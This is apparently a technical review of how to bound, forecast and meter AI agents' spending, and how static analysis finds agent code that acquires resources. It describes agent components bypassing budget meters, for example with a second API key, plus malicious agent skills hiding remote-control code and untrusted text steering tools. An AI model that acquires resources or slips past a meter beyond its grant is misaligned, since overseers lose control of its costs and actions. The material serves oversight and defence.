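The formula gives a bound only if something limits each of its terms. A loop that runs "until the model reports that it has finished" has no ranking function, because nothing in the code determines what the model will report. The same loop with a counter that stops at 40 has an obvious one. For the build-log component, the code or its configuration would have to fix:

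- the number of steps in a run
- the number of output tokens per call
- the number of attempts at each call
- the fan-out, meaning how many sub-agents an agent may start, and whether those may start more
- the length of the starting context and of each tool output

Retries and fan-out multiply when they are nested. If a software library makes three attempts at each request and the component makes three attempts at each call to the library, one request can be tried up to nine times. If each of the eight sub-agents may start eight of its own, there can be 72 sub-agents in all, and the worst-case cost rises to about 900 dollars.

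The provider or the surrounding code has to enforce a component's token limit through a setting that the component cannot change. Stating the limit in the prompt is not enough. Ye and Tan cite work on a system called TALE in which models often exceeded the token budget they were told to keep to when that budget was tight.

Output limits often fail to cover hidden reasoning tokens, which some models generate and the provider bills as output but leaves out of the reply. The bound holds if the limit covers these tokens, but if it covers only the visible reply, 2,000 reasoning tokens per step are enough to take the example over 5 dollars. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this reasoning may not stay in the context, in which case the provider bills for it only once because later steps don't read it again.

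Tool outputs are harder to bound, because their length depends on data that doesn't exist yet. A failed build can produce a very long log, and the whole log is billed again at every later step. Cutting every tool output at a fixed length restores the bound, but may remove the line showing why the build failed. Without a cut, the model's maximum input length still gives a crude bound. If that maximum is 200,000 tokens, 40 calls cost at most about 24 dollars at the example's prices.

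*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 budget overruns by agents and proposes a way to prevent them. It discusses amortised analysis among the typed approaches related to its proposal.

### Estimates from deployment files

The build-log component's deployment file allows up to 20 machines, which the token formula leaves out. Their cost is the number of machines × hourly price × hours. Tools such as Infracost automate this calculation for Terraform, a widely used format for describing cloud resources. They read the file, look up the provider's list prices and estimate the cost before anyone creates the resources.

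The file usually specifies the type of machine and the maximum number, but often not how many hours they will run. At an illustrative price of 0.10 dollars an hour, 20 machines cost 4 dollars if they shut down after two hours, and 1,440 dollars if they keep running for 30 days. A reviewer who wants an upper bound has to use the maximum number of machines, because an estimate based on the minimum or usual number is a forecast.

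Charges that depend on use, such as network traffic, storage requests and calls to hosted functions, can't be calculated from the deployment file alone. Someone has to assume a volume of use, and the estimate is only as accurate as that assumption. The estimate also leaves out any machines that the component's code creates while it runs, so a component with a low estimate could still be expensive.

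### Can models forecast their own use?

The team can't tell from the upper bound of 100 dollars what an ordinary night will cost. In the measurements by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem used on average about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Expert ratings of a problem's difficulty predicted its token use only weakly. In expensive runs, the agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, and their results were not reliably more accurate.

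Bai and colleagues also asked each agent to estimate its token use before it started. The agent could inspect the code and run commands but was not to attempt the repair. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and all eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. Two older models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent under 6% as much.

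Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether forecasts improve once a run is under way. They recorded a complete run without telling the agent to economise. They then replayed the run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or say that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the run was already complete, the estimate could not affect it, and the researchers knew the right answer.

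The test covered five models in four settings. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. Search-R1 consists of questions that need several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens. The other two settings were SWE-bench and Warehouse, where the model ran a simulated supply business with limits on money, time and storage. Each model had 64 runs in SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other settings.

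The models' intervals usually missed the true remaining cost. In successful runs, they contained it in 6.5% to 44.3% of cases on SWE-bench, depending on the model, and the best result in any setting was 50.2%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on Warehouse. All five models guessed too low more often than too high in every setting. On Warehouse, extrapolating the spending so far often predicted the final cost about as well as the model did, although the models were mostly better at predicting storage.

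Models that were better at the task were not much better at forecasting. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and estimate quality. They say it was calculated across 20 combinations of model and setting, but Warehouse has no success rate, so it is unclear what the figure is based on.

Models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Even so, stopping a run at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied between settings. On SWE-bench they ranged from 7% to 51%, with no false alarms in the samples. Warehouse, where the researchers had set targets that were unreachable in half the cases, contributed some of the largest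 savings and most of the false alarms.

On Sokoban, training raised a small model's accuracy on the simpler judgement, whether a run would succeed, from 25.5% to about 90%. The coverage of its intervals rose less, from 10.5% to 47%. The 47% applies to that model on Sokoban, although the abstract presents it as a general ceiling. After the same kind of training, coverage was 56.7% on Search-R1, 78.5% on Warehouse and 0% on SWE-bench.

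These results are a better guide to effort than to bills, because the SWE-bench counts leave out history that the agent rereads. In the build-log example, that history accounts for about 95% of the input tokens. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and newer models may do better. Three people worked on both *BAGEN* and the study by Bai and colleagues, so the two findings of optimism are not fully independent.

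Ouyang and colleagues, whose token counts do include re-read history, trained a small statistical model on records of earlier runs and compared it with four other forecasting methods, including the agents' own estimates. Before a run, it was on average slightly worse than the best of the others. After some calls had finished, its error was 27.8% lower. For GPT-5.4, its pre-run ranges were meant to contain the true total 90% of the time and did so 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the agent's own ranges.

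The statistical model did poorly on a new type of task, but it beat the agents' own estimates once it had data from 20 tasks of that type. A component that runs every night would produce that much data in about three weeks, if the team records its resource use and the logs stay roughly similar. Until then, the limits in the code are a better basis for approving the component than the model's own estimate.

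## Why do agents overrun their budgets, and what can a meter stop?

A limit on steps or dollars holds only if software checks it during the run and can stop the run. *Token Budgets*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, catalogues cases in which this check was missing, faulty or too late. It has 110 entries from 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026. Khan classes 63 of them as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun that had already happened. The rest are 28 gaps that a maintainer acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

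### What went wrong in the catalogue

Khan started from GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars that either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway spending. He searched their public bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept a report if it gave a loss in dollars or a jump in tokens, if it described a specific mechanism, or if a maintainer had acknowledged it. He then sorted the reports by the mechanism behind the cost.

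| Mechanism | What happens | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | The agent keeps repeating a call | 27 | 12 |
| Poor view of costs | Usage figures are missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | The text sent to the model grows without limit | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | Stored data drives up the cost | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget | The framework has no overall cap, or a broken one | 12 | 6 |
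| Delegation | Several sub-agents draw on one budget | 11 | 6 |
| Dropped settings | The framework ignores an option meant for the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | Media files inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

The largest loss was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the program got stuck compacting its context. A framework put an image into the prompt as text, which took about 254,000 input tokens. Monitoring can also use many tokens. One framework used a second model to observe the agent, and a single call to the observer reached 2 million tokens. The maintainers of another framework decided not to shorten old steps in the context because this could cause silent errors. Cutting every tool output at a fixed length involves the same trade-off.

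The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independent projects, but not how common they are, because Khan picked projects partly for having had this problem. As a check, he also looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without that filter and found candidate cases in 12. He coded these cases alone, most of them from only the title and first comment. Neither search covers closed-source products.

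The counts by mechanism are rough. A second reader classified the same entries, and the two readers' agreement on the mechanism had a kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Many disagreements concerned entries that fit two mechanisms, such as a report that a framework ignored the user's limit on retries. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts this result by stating that nobody measured agreement on the mechanisms. Agreement on the type of report was much higher, at 0.837, but this doesn't quite validate the figure of 63, because the readers used labels such as "fixed bug" and "unfixed bug", which together cover 82 entries, and Khan then separated out the confirmed incidents using his own judgement.

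Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but a collection of bug reports would rarely include such a case, since people usually report overruns only after being charged.

### Checking after the call or reserving before it

A meter that reads the cost after each call works as follows:

1. Before a call, it compares the total spent so far with the budget.
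2. If the total is below the budget, it lets the call go ahead.
3. When the reply arrives, it reads the usage figures and adds the price to the total.

If the build-log component has no step limit, and its context and prices are the same as before, it has spent $4.98 of its $5 after 44 calls. The meter allows call 45, which costs 21 cents and brings the total to $5.20. The first call it can refuse is call 46. The overrun is small here, but the last call is usually the most expensive because the context keeps growing.

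A meter can refuse in time if it reserves the money first:

1. Before a call, it estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output.
2. If the estimate is more than the remaining balance, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it subtracts the estimate from the balance and lets the call go ahead.
4. When the reply arrives, it returns the difference between the estimate and the actual charge.

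The money spent, the money reserved and the balance always add up to the budget. The balance never falls below zero, and no call costs more than its reservation, so total spending can't exceed the budget. With a perfect estimate, the component would stop after call 44, having spent $4.98.

Khan compared the two approaches on a retry loop from a real bug report, using Claude Sonnet 4. He ran the loop 30 times on each of five existing set-ups and 30 times with his own Rust library, which reserves part of the budget before each call. The five set-ups went over budget in every run, and the library never did. Three of the five limit only the number of steps or turns, so they could not enforce a dollar limit. The other two, a small cost-tracking function and a proxy called LiteLLM, added up dollars but checked the total after each call. Khan had set the models to give nearly the same output every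 time, so the 30 runs are not independent observations. His method also had no overruns in a more varied set of 160 runs.

When only one agent was spending, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did as well as the Rust library.

Developers may use step limits instead of budgets because frameworks provide step limits. Ye and Tan compared eight major agent frameworks and found that all had iteration limits and timeouts, but none had a built-in cost budget or a rule keeping sub-agents' budgets within the parent's.

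Accounts differ on when Ye and Tan's system, Agent Contracts, refuses a call. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, say its monitor checks between actions, which fits the overrun in one of Ye and Tan's trials. Khan says it refuses before the call. However, in one of his tests the software raised an error in every trial, so he enforced the cap through other code. The refusals in that test are therefore weak evidence about Agent Contracts. A later test with a corrected set-up found no overruns. Both accounts could be right, because Khan adds that the system refuses calls in advance only if the program uses its advance check at every call.

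### The price of reserving

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it usually exceeds the actual cost. Khan's default method, which estimates the input by multiplying the request's size in bytes by a safety margin, reserved 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean ratio was 6.2 and the median 2.5, so some calls were over-reserved far more than the rest.

The meter returns the excess after each call, but a high estimate still makes it refuse calls earlier. If it reserved five times the true cost, the build-log component would have to stop after 40 calls, having spent $4.17. Call 41 would cost only about 20 cents, but the meter would need to reserve 98 cents, and only 83 cents would remain.

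Something similar happened in a trial of Khan's library on a Rust agent framework. With a 5-cent cap, the meter allowed only 22 of 40 tasks, and about a fifth of the money was unspent.

An adaptive version of Khan's method lowered the median estimate to 2.11 times the actual cost without slowing the calls. Counting the tokens exactly with the provider's own tokenizer brought the median close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The count can also become wrong without warning if the provider changes its tokenizer.

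If the estimate is too low, an agent can overspend despite the reservation. A coarser estimator led to overspending on two providers' models in a Python simulation. Even the default method leaves little room for error with Anthropic's models. Its safety margin for them is 2, and in the worst case Khan found, which involved complicated tool descriptions, the estimate before the margin was too low by a factor of 1.88.

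A meter can also stay within budget by allowing no work. In one of Khan's comparisons, the estimate for a single call was about six times the whole budget, so every system that reserved budget in advance refused every call. Having zero overruns is correct behaviour in such a test, but it doesn't show how well the meter works when the budget is large enough to allow calls.

### When several sub-agents share a balance

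Reserving works only if nothing else can use the balance between the check and the subtraction. Suppose three sub-agents share 60 units of money and each is about to make a call that costs 23. All three check the balance, see 60 and go ahead before any of them records its spending. Each sub-agent's code looks correct when read on its own, but together they spend 69. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which operation happens first.

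The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve from it. Another is to divide the budget beforehand, so that the sub-agents don't share a balance. Khan tested both with Claude Haiku 4.5, using three sub-agents and an estimated cost of 31 units per call, where one unit is a thousandth of a cent.

| Set-up | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
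|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Dividing the budget can leave every sub-agent unable to work. With 60 units, each sub-agent got 20, which was less than the estimate for one call, so none of them could do anything. With a lock and the same 60 units, one sub-agent could work.

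The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt that cost 1 unit per call, so three calls would have cost 3 units and stayed under 60 even without a lock. The lock did refuse two of the three sub-agents, but the locked Python version is better evidence that a lock prevents overruns. Khan built the unlocked program to reproduce the race, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. In his tests with other budgets, the unlocked program overspent only when three calls together cost more than the budget.

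### Budgets that a program cannot copy

Programmers forget locks, and a reviewer can easily overlook a missing one. Khan's library uses affine types to prevent this mistake. A value with an affine type can be used at most once, and the compiler rejects code that would use it again.

In Rust, this follows from the rule that a value has one owner at a time. When a program splits $2 off a $5 budget for a sub-agent, it replaces the original budget with two new ones, of $3 and $2. If a later line tries to spend from the original $5, the program doesn't compile. Spending also replaces the old budget with a smaller one. Copying a budget is a compile error too, because the type has no copy operation. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the mistakes behind the race, and the compiler rejected all of them.

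Affine types allow a program to leave a value unused, which suits budgets because an unused budget can only lead to underspending. Ordinary subtraction at runtime, not the types, enforces the dollar limit. The types ensure that no part of the program subtracts from a stale or duplicate balance.

A locked counter also had no overruns, so the benefit is that nobody has to remember the lock. This seems useful for generated components, since the compiler can check every new version and a reviewer doesn't have to search for the race by hand. But the protection has several gaps:

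- Code that can call the function for creating budgets can give itself a new one. This would be an acquisition, because it raises the ceiling. A reviewer can find every place where the source code calls this function.
- A software library that uses Rust's "unsafe" features could forge a budget.
- The types work within one process and cannot protect a balance that several machines share.
- A component that sends requests to the provider without going through the budget library escapes the meter altogether.

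Another, more practical obstacle is that none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. Python has no affine types, so most existing agents would have to rely on run-time checks.

### Replies that never arrive

A system can also overspend when its arithmetic is right but its network is unreliable. Zhu and Wang describe a system with permission for two payments, one by each of its sub-agents, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The program in charge waits, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's share to the pool. B uses that share for another payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The system has made three payments with permission for two, although the shares never added up to more than two.

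One solution is to reserve the money for each request and treat it as spent once the request may have reached the other side. The money stays reserved until a trustworthy record shows whether the payment happened. If no such record appears, it stays reserved permanently, because the passing of time doesn't prove that the request failed. Each request also carries a fixed identifier, so repeating it doesn't count as a new payment.

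Zhu and Wang prove that this method keeps spending within the budget if every payment goes through a trusted gateway and the records are reliable. They found no violations in tests that included deliberate crashes, but they did not test the method in a real deployment. They also show that sub-agents that lose contact with one another can't all remain free to spend the same dollar, because none of them can tell whether another has already spent it. Sub-agents that have to keep working through a network failure therefore need separate shares of the budget, even though one may run out while another has money left.

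This affects the build-log component's retries. If a model call times out, the provider may still have done the work and charged for it. A meter that refunds the reservation after every timeout could allow a long series of calls that it counts as free. Khan's library avoids this by counting the reservation as spent when a call fails.

### Hidden reasoning and wrong usage figures

The argument for reservation assumes that the provider won't bill for more output than the program allowed. Khan argues that this is false for reasoning models because the output limit doesn't cover their hidden tokens, which he puts at 5 to 50 times the visible output. For these models, he therefore recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls on reasoning, with his library as a second layer of protection.

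This objection is probably too broad. *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, repeats the company's guidance that max_output_tokens covers both hidden reasoning and the final answer. An OpenAI help page also describes it as a cap on the tokens the model generates. The confusion may come from an older setting, max_tokens. Atty, writing for OpenAI in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, explains that max_tokens used to describe both the tokens a model generated and the tokens a user received. The o1 models generated more tokens than they returned, so OpenAI introduced a new setting for them. A reviewer should check which setting a component uses and what it covers for that model.

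Even when the setting covers everything, the meter has to reserve enough for the longest possible reasoning by a reasoning model. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on some of these tasks. A lower limit would reduce the reservation, but the model might use up its allowance on reasoning before it reaches an answer.

Refunds also depend on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan lists four bug reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one framework, and notes that a client that cancels a reply halfway may never receive the final figures. He simulated the effect with 1,000 sessions at each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions went over budget, and the average overrun across all 1,000 was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the total with the true bill after every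 third call reduced that average to 23%. A program could also avoid the problem by never taking refunds, but it would then count each inflated reservation in full as money spent.

### Limits outside the agent

All the meters described so far except the proxy run inside the agent's own program. Limits in the surrounding system are harder for a component to avoid, but each covers only certain resources.

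| Limit | What it restricts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor limit | Processor time per period | The component runs more slowly |
| Memory limit | Memory in use | The system slows or kills processes |
| Process limit | Number of processes | An attempt to start another fails |
| WebAssembly fuel | Instructions | The program stops or pauses |
| Gateway budget | Money spent through the gateway | The gateway refuses requests |
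| Provider's output limit | Model tokens in one reply | The reply ends |
| Provider's spend limit | Money spent by an account or project | The provider can refuse requests |
| Rate limit | Requests or model tokens per minute | The provider refuses requests for a while |
| Billing alert | Nothing | Someone receives a message |

The operating system can limit a whole group of processes. *Control Group v2*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a processor limit that sets how much time a group can use in each period. A group allowed 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000 can use half of one processor's time. The limit never ends the program, so a component could run at half speed for a year. Memory has a soft limit and a hard limit. The soft limit slows processes down and can be exceeded in extreme conditions. If a group reaches the hard limit and the system cannot free enough memory,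 the system kills a process in the group, although usage may briefly exceed the limit first.

Group limits are useful for components that start other processes, because a group's measurements include its subgroups. One command can also kill every process in a group and its subgroups, including processes that are just starting. However, none of these limits counts model tokens, so a component that waits all night for a model's replies can run up a large bill while using hardly any processor time.

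WebAssembly, an instruction format for running code inside another program, allows a more exact limit. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes a fuel system that works like Ethereum's gas, except that the surrounding program can also pause the code when the fuel runs out and later resume or end it. The same code with the same fuel normally stops at the same place. Wasmtime can also interrupt code after a period of real time. This slows the code by about 10%, less than fuel does, but the stopping place can vary between runs.

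A fuel meter can be exact because the amount of fuel each instruction uses is fixed in advance. The price of a model call depends on the reply, so a dollar meter can only estimate it before the call. Fuel can't replace a dollar meter, because sending a request takes few instructions even when the reply is expensive.

A gateway is a server that forwards requests to the model provider and tracks spending. If the gateway holds the real API key, the component can't bypass the gateway without obtaining another key. To avoid overruns, the gateway must still reserve money from the budget before each call, which the LiteLLM proxy in Khan's comparison did not do. Newer versions of a gateway may behave differently, so a team should test this with a small budget and a call that would exceed it.

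Provider limits are the hardest to bypass, because the provider can refuse to do the work. But a limit on the output of one call doesn't restrict the number of calls, and an account's spend limit doesn't show which of several agents spent the money or count what they spent with another provider. Khan therefore recommends a provider's limit as an outer boundary, with a separate budget for each agent inside it.

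A rate limit caps how fast a component can spend money, but not the total it spends. With a limit of 100,000 input tokens a minute and the example's price of $3 per million, a component could spend $144 in eight hours without exceeding the limit. The build-log component's budget for the night is only $5.

A billing alert only helps once the provider has processed the charges and somebody has read the message, and an agent can keep spending until then. The two agents that ran up $47,000 in eleven days spent about $4,300 a day on average, so each day of delay would have cost roughly that much. An alert is still worth having because it uses the provider's figures for the whole account, so it can reveal spending that never passed through the component's meter, such as calls made with a second key.

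## How does static analysis find code that can acquire resources?

Static analysis can find the code that creates the build-log component's second API key before the component runs. The usual method is capability inference, which determines which capabilities a piece of code could use. A capability is a right to perform a kind of operation, such as opening a network connection or starting another program.

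### Tracing capabilities through a program

Capslock, a tool that Google released in 2023, does this for programs in the Go language. Go programs normally reach files, the network and other programs through functions in Go's standard library, so the analysis starts from those functions. The whole check has four steps:

1. List the sensitive functions and give each a label, such as "network" for a function that sends a web request.
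2. Build a call graph of the component and the libraries it uses.
3. Start at each sensitive function and work backwards through the graph, adding its label to every function that can reach it.
4. Compare the labels on the component's entry point with what the component declares, or with what the team has granted.

Capslock comes with a list for the first step and automates the next two. For each label, it can also show a chain of calls leading to the sensitive function.

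Let S(f) be the labels that the list gives to function f itself, and let g₁ to gₙ be the functions that f can call. The full set of labels is then

L(f) = S(f) ∪ L(g₁) ∪ … ∪ L(gₙ)

The analysis looks for the smallest sets that satisfy this for every function. It terminates even when functions call each other, because it only adds labels and there are finitely many to add. Loops don't complicate it the way they complicate bounding resource consumption, because a function gets the same label whether it could open one connection or a million.

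Suppose the coding agent wrote the build-log component in Go. Leaving out the sub-agents, its functions might look like this:

| Function | What it does | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| main | Calls cleanLog, summarise and postTicket | files, exec, network |
| cleanLog | Reads a log and runs a shell command on it | files, exec |
| summarise | Calls callModel | network |
| callModel | Sends a web request, and calls createKey if authentication fails | network |
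| createKey | Sends a web request | network |
| postTicket | Sends a web request | network |

The team's grant covers reading logs, calling the model and posting tickets, so a reviewer would expect the labels "files" and "network", but not "exec", which means starting other programs. The chain of calls runs from main through cleanLog to the library function that starts a program, so the reviewer can go straight to that line and ask what the shell command is for.

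The key creation doesn't show up in main's labels. createKey sends a web request, so its label is "network", which main would have even without createKey.

Capslock lets users supply their own list, so the team could give createKey a label such as "creates a credential". The label would then propagate through callModel and summarise to main. But someone has to know that createKey needs the label. This is easy if the code uses a provider's client library, because the library's key-creating function can be listed once for all components. It is harder if the code sends a plain web request, because a request for a summary and a request for a key then differ only in their address and contents. The shell command has the same problem, because the label "exec" covers everything the command could do, including starting a cloud machine through the provider's command-line program.

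### Possible operations and actual ones

The component calls createKey only when authentication fails, which may never happen. The call graph includes the call anyway, so with the extra label, the analysis flags the component even if it never creates a key. This is called over-approximation, because the analysis covers some runs that never occur in order to cover every possible one. Calls with several possible targets have a similar effect. If a program saves its results through an object that could be a local file or a remote server, the graph may include both, and the program gets the "network" label even if it only writes to a file.

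A missing label is therefore more informative than a present one. If "exec" is missing at the entry point, no path in the graph leads to starting a program. Its presence shows only that the code might start one, as with Miller and Shapiro's upper bound on authority. However, the conclusion drawn from a missing label is only as reliable as the graph. Capslock has separate labels for code that it can't follow reliably, such as calls into C, and a reviewer should read these as "unknown".

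Abstract interpretation is the general theory behind analyses of this kind. Instead of running a program on actual values, the analyser runs it on coarse descriptions that are guaranteed to include those values. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies the idea in a tool called SkillFortify. Its description of a skill consists of an access level for each of eight resource types, including files, the network, the shell and databases. The levels are ordered:

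none < read < write < admin

SkillFortify treats a web address in the skill as at least "read" access to the network, a request that sends data as "write" access to the network, and a shell command as "write" access to the shell. For each resource, it keeps the highest level it finds and reports a violation if that level is higher than the declared one. If the build-log component declared only that it reads files and writes to the network, its shell command would be a violation.

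Bhardwaj proves that if the tool finds no violations, no run of the skill exceeds its declared levels. The proof covers only the operations that the tool extracts from the text, so it doesn't cover a command that the skill assembles from fragments while running.

In a test on 540 generated skills, SkillFortify flagged 250 of 270 malicious ones and none of the 270 benign ones. A catalogue of known attack patterns was enough for all 250 detections. The lack of false alarms reflects how the benign skills were made. Bhardwaj points out that it doesn't follow from the proof, since an over-approximation should, if anything, produce some false alarms. Real skills often run commands and use the network for good reasons, so the false alarm rate in practice could be much higher.

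### Components that mix code and prose

A skill may consist entirely of instructions, in which case there is no call graph to build. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, deal with this by describing code, instructions and metadata with the same list of 29 capabilities. For each skill, they build two sets:

- D, the capabilities that the skill declares in its metadata and description
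- A, the capabilities that its code and instructions use

Fixed rules analyse the code and the structured metadata, and a language model reads the prose. The model has to quote a passage from the skill for each capability it reports, and the software discards the claim if the quotation isn't in the skill. Capabilities that the analysis finds but the skill doesn't declare form the set A \ D, and those that the skill declares but never uses form D \ A. The code analysis is most thorough for Python, where it follows data from function to function. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it only matches patterns within a single file.

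If the build-log component's description mentioned only summaries and tickets, this method could report both the shell command and the key creation. But the coding agent wrote both the description and the code, so if it had added "creates a new key when needed" to the description, A and D would match and the check would find nothing. To find acquisitions that nobody approved, a team should compare A with its own grant instead of the component's description.

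Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from one public registry and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. The figure was 91% when they counted each skill separately and included mismatches that fitted none of their categories. These percentages are a poor guide to how many skills have undeclared capabilities, because only 135,187 of the 250,706 mismatches were of that kind. The others were capabilities that the skills declared but didn't use.

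Estimates of how accurate these results are vary with who checks them. Two people, one of them an author, looked at 150 mismatches and reached a verdict on 122. They found that the evidence supported between 88% and 98% of the claims. Two language models that had no part in the extraction checked 167 claims about capabilities, and one upheld 74% while the other upheld 49%. A panel of three models, including the one that did the extraction, estimated that the system found roughly 65–70% of the capabilities actually present. If that is right, a capability missing from these results is weaker evidence that the code lacks it than a missing Capslock label would be.

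Wu and colleagues also tested whether the extracted evidence helps a model recognise malicious skills. The system found 93% of 404 malicious skills when given the evidence, and wrongly flagged 11 of 502 harmless ones. Most of the malicious skills were synthetic. The system found 28 of the 44 real ones, while the same model without the evidence found 14. In one case, a skill for editing presentations declared only file access but contained an encoded program that gave an outsider remote control of the computer. The model judged the skill safe, but the system overrode that judgment by applying a fixed rule about encoded code.

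*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for Python agents and their deployment files. It follows data from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations, and it searches the configuration for exposed credentials and for tool servers with excessive privileges. Because it checks for vulnerabilities, it may well miss code that creates a key as its author intended.

### Manifests that a model writes

Many components have no declaration to compare their code with. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the missing declarations for servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Each declaration, called a manifest, lists the capabilities a server needs, based on its code and documentation. A smaller model writes five drafts, and a larger one merges them. When the server runs, an isolated container blocks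 everything the manifest doesn't cover.

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from a small number of replies. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers, about three quarters of whom never answered. The percentages in the paper correspond to 17 manifests that developers accepted, 4 that they rejected and 4 still under discussion. The 17 accepted manifests are 81% of the 21 that developers either accepted or rejected.

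Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. They decided whether each server needed each of 17 capabilities, and the generated manifests matched 787 of these 816 decisions (96.5%). Most servers need only a few of the capabilities, so even an empty manifest would get most of the decisions right. In the 29 disagreements, the model missed 23 capabilities and added 6. The paper reports a precision of 0.94 (the share of listed capabilities that were correct) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of needed capabilities that were listed). These figures don't fit the counts, because having more misses than additions should make recall lower than precision.

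If the manifest lacks a capability that the server needs, the container blocks the server from using it, and someone will probably notice. An unnecessary capability breaks nothing and can stay in the manifest for years.

A generated manifest also describes what the code does, which may be more than the task needs. The manifest for the build-log component would include running shell commands because the code runs one. One developer in the study pointed out a similar problem, that a server didn't need to read files because it only called web services. AgentBound asks the user to narrow general capabilities to particular folders and web addresses before the server runs. This would stop the build-log component from getting a key from an unrelated company, but not from its own model provider if the provider creates keys at an address the component is already allowed to contact.

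### Several tools and a model that chooses among them

An ordinary call graph of a whole agent can also miss data that passes between tools through shared memory. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two tools. One fetches news and leaves its access token in memory that both tools share. The other sends the contents of that memory to a service that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless, and neither calls the other, but if the model uses both, the service receives a token it should never have had.

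ACaM represents the model as a part of the program that can call any of its tools. It also records every channel through which data can pass, such as files, shared memory and web requests. Static analysis then follows secrets and untrusted data through these channels and resolves as many questions as it can. A language model handles the questions that depend on what the code means, such as whether a condition checks the user's privileges, but it can't override the static analysis's findings.

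Santra and colleagues checked the results against their own annotations of 24 agents, of which 10 were real and 14 were versions of these with a hidden leak. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. ACaM scored 0.983, static analysis alone 0.934, and the best of 12 set-ups with only a language model 0.814. When reconstructing the leaks, language models alone usually identified the secret and where it left the agent, but they failed to give the full sequence of calls in between in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. These results favour the combined method, although 14 of the 24 agents were variants of the other ten.

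Nobody can predict which tools the model will call, so ACaM assumes that any tool output that reaches the model could influence every other tool. In 43 unmodified agents, it found 1,920 risky paths, 1,692 of which let outside text influence the model. Almost any agent that reads web pages has such a path, so these reports are correct but don't help a reviewer tell one agent from another. The 123 most serious paths, which involve running code or exposing credentials, are more useful, and a manual review confirmed that all of them exist in the code. For the rest, the paper relies mainly on a language model, which confirmed over 98% of the candidates. The paper also reports ten working exploits, but six of them run code and belong to the most serious group, so only four support the remaining paths.

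### Which vocabularies name an acquisition?

Each of these tools' vocabularies has several entries for capabilities that let a component acquire resources, such as network access, but very few entries name an acquisition itself, such as creating a key.

| Source | Entries that permit acquisition | Entries that name an acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Capslock | Network access, starting programs | None on the standard list, but users can add them |
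| Wu and colleagues | Outbound connections, shell commands, reading credentials | Creating a credential |
| Bhardwaj | Network and shell access | The "admin" level, which no rule assigns |
| Bühler and colleagues | Outbound connections, system commands | None |
| Santra and colleagues | External communication, starting processes, reading secrets | None among the 19 fixed properties |

Only one of the five has a working entry for an acquisition, and none has an entry for starting a cloud machine, opening an account or raising a limit. Bhardwaj's "admin" level comes close, since it means the power to give others access. But none of the listed rules can assign it, so a request that creates a key counts as writing to the network, just like a request that posts a ticket. ACaM has a "capability escalation" property, but it refers to code whose behavior depends on the user's role. ACaM can also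 propose extra properties for a particular agent, and one of these could describe an acquisition, but this is not guaranteed.

Even Wu and colleagues make little use of their entry for creating credentials. They rate creating a credential as severe as reading one, and they report all credential capabilities together, so their survey doesn't show how many skills create keys. Their list of possible intentions includes acquiring permissions beyond the declared scope, but none of the 163,754 mismatches they classified received this label. This is weak evidence that such skills are rare. Nobody checked the intention labels by hand, and one rule labels credential use combined with outbound network access as "credential theft", so a skill that creates a key over the network could easily have received that label instead.

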